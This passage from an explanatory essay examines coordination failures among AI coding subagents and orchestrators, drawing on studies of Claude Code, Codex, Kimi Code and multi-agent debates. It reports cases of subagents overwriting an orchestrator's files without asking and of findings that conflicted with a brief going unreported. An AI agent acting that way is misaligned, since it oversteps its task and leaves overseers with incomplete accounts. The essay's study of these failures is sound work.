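| No agreement on how two subagents' parts fit together | 5 | 0.6% | Often |
| Necessary work that no agent was responsible for | 16 | 2.0% | Often |
| Assignment too large for one subagent | 9 | 1.1% | Often |
| Conflicting changes to shared files or settings | 267 | 33.2% | If the subagent noticed the conflict |
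| Too much delegation for the available time | 154 | 19.2% | Rarely, and it would take more time |
| Subagent stopped before it had finished | 128 | 15.9% | Rarely |
| All others | 202 | 25.1% | Rarely |

The first four rows contain 53 instances, or 6.6 percent of the total. Adding every conflict over shared files and settings raises this to 320, or 40 percent. The true share is probably much closer to the lower figure, because subagents often had no sign of a conflict.

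In one Claude Code run, two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests. The first didn't realize it was now using the second one's files, so it had nothing to ask the orchestrator about. Giving each subagent a separate folder would have prevented the problem without any messages.

In one Codex run, the orchestrator wrote and built a program, and a subagent later replaced two of its files with a different design. The subagent could have checked whether the files already existed and asked before overwriting them. Uncoordinated changes to the same or related files made up 63 percent of all the problems Li and colleagues found in Codex, so it might be worth adding such a rule to the briefs Codex subagents receive.

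The case closest to the billing job comes from Kimi Code, where one subagent wrote functions for handling file permissions and another wrote the tests. The functions returned permissions as whole numbers, while the tests expected text such as "755". Each part was reasonable alone, but the first combined test run produced nine failures, which the orchestrator had to resolve. Either subagent could have asked about the format, but only if it had realized there was a choice to make. Specifying the format in both briefs would have been simpler.

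Many of these problems also did little damage. In the Codex run with the overwritten files, the program passed its test after some extra work. In another run, the orchestrator left a requirement out of a brief, and the result still passed every test. The counts therefore measure how often coordination went wrong, not how much damage it caused.

Nearly a fifth of the instances involved too much delegation. In a typical case, the orchestrator launched so many investigators and reviewers that it ran out of time to build the program. Encouraging subagents to ask more questions could make that problem worse.

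Li and colleagues also found runs in which a subagent's message arrived in time to help. In one Codex run, the orchestrator was writing solutions to a set of security exercises while a subagent studied the cryptography. The subagent found that one attack had to use a number specific to a particular elliptic curve. The orchestrator was still working when the message arrived, so it could immediately use this finding to correct the general method in its code. The solution passed every check, whereas Codex had failed the same task without subagents.

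### Reports that came too late or changed nothing

A project can fail even when a subagent reports a serious problem. In one Kimi Code run, the orchestrator divided a software package among five subagents but did not assign the central module to any of them. One subagent later reported that it could not test the whole package because parts were missing. The final package passed none of the official tests.

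This subagent did what an escalation rule would require, but under Kimi Code's batch system, the orchestrator could respond only after all five subagents had finished. If the brief had required each subagent to check its dependencies before starting and return at once if one was missing, the warning might have come earlier, though the orchestrator would still have had to wait for the other four.

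*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures that covers poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and weak checking of results. It includes failing to ask for clarification as a separate failure type. The work is now mainly of historical interest for products like these, because research at the time focused on systems whose developers had fixed the agents' roles and procedures in advance.

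None of the 28 problem types in Li and colleagues' newer classification is a failure to ask. An unasked question would be counted under its cause or result, such as an incomplete brief or an overwritten file. The audit of message errors behind AgentAsk similarly classified what was wrong with each message. Comparing the frequency of unasked questions across these studies would therefore be misleading.

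Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied what agents do after someone raises an objection. They analyzed 3,211 failed debates in which several agents answered the same question, read one another's answers and could then change their own. The agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9 percent of these debates and had problems reaching agreement in 83.4 percent.

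The first figure is less informative than it sounds, because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35 percent, but agents kept a wrong interpretation of the problem in 60 percent of failed debates and only 8 percent of successful ones. Part of this gap may come from the labelling. A language model labelled the successful debates without knowing how they ended, while the labels for the failed ones started from summaries of what had gone wrong.

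Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents look up evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Teams made up of a single model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more often failed to recover, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to shared blind spots.

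These were debates among open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, not jobs that an orchestrator had divided into parts. Giving some groups a hierarchy made their answers switch back and forth less but didn't reduce failures overall. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often current orchestrators ignore a warning, but it supports the earlier advice to send the evidence along with the doubt.

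### When Claude Code stops to ask people

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest record of when a deployed agent asks questions. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and mostly concerns Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but its requests for clarification increased faster and were more frequent than the interruptions.

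Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. That's plausible, but complex tasks also tend to take longer and involve more decisions, so an agent that asked questions at a fixed rate per step, without any judgement, would also ask more on them. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking needless questions or asking at the wrong moments, and that features such as planning mode may affect the results.

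More experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. They also more often let Claude work without their approval for each action, so they seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to watching and stepping in.

Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for its own stops in 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

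| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
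| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The most common stop, to offer a choice, resembles the question about hundredths and thousandths. An orchestrator could answer many such questions. But it can't invent a password or approve an action for the user, so most of the 23 percent of stops for credentials, access or approval would still need a person. If subagents' questions are similar, an orchestrator could save time by collecting access and approvals before it delegates.

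The interruptions are indirect evidence of under-asking. In almost a third of them, the user supplied missing context or corrected Claude. Some of these must have happened because Claude didn't ask a question it should have asked, but others followed simple mistakes that it had no reason to suspect.

Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A rule that an agent must always ask before an irreversible step would apply to about one action in 125. Those interruptions seem worthwhile to prevent the worst mistakes, provided the agent can identify the irreversible steps. Claude classified the actions and saw each one in context, but not the customer's wider system, so it could have missed some. For example, deleting an old price column looks harmless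 to an agent that doesn't know the new column has lost information.

In the same study, Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic counted only questions to users, so the study can't show whether that training also works for a subagent whose only contact is another copy of Claude.

### Questions that are missing from the logs

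A log records the questions an agent asked, but seldom the ones it should have asked. If 100 subtasks produce 12 questions, the subagents may have met 12 surprises and reported them all, or met 60 and reported only a fifth. Benchmarks such as HiL-Bench avoid this problem because their designers know how many gaps they planted in the tasks.

Li and colleagues could find some of the missing communication because they had official tests and a second run of the same task to compare against. Companies rarely have either for everyday work. The error in the billing job would also be hard to catch, because every test that uses dollars passes and the subagent reports success. Nobody would have a reason to open the log unless a Kuwaiti customer's accountant complained about a five-fils discrepancy.

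Logs are also poor evidence of whether subagents ask too often. In the billing example, a subagent that thinks there is a 10 percent chance the brief is wrong expects to lose 10 by obeying and 8 by asking a reliable orchestrator, so it should ask, even though the orchestrator will tell it to carry on nine times out of ten. A developer who reads those logs might conclude that 90 percent of the questions were a waste and tell subagents to stop asking them, which would increase the average loss.

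An audit could provide better evidence if it included successful runs. A developer could take a random sample of finished subtasks and have a reviewer compare each transcript with the brief and the user's original request. The reviewer would list every finding that conflicted with the brief, then count how many the subagent had reported. This could reveal a dinar price that passed through the conversion without comment. The audit would still miss surprises the subagent never encountered, such as an unexpected currency in a table it didn't open.
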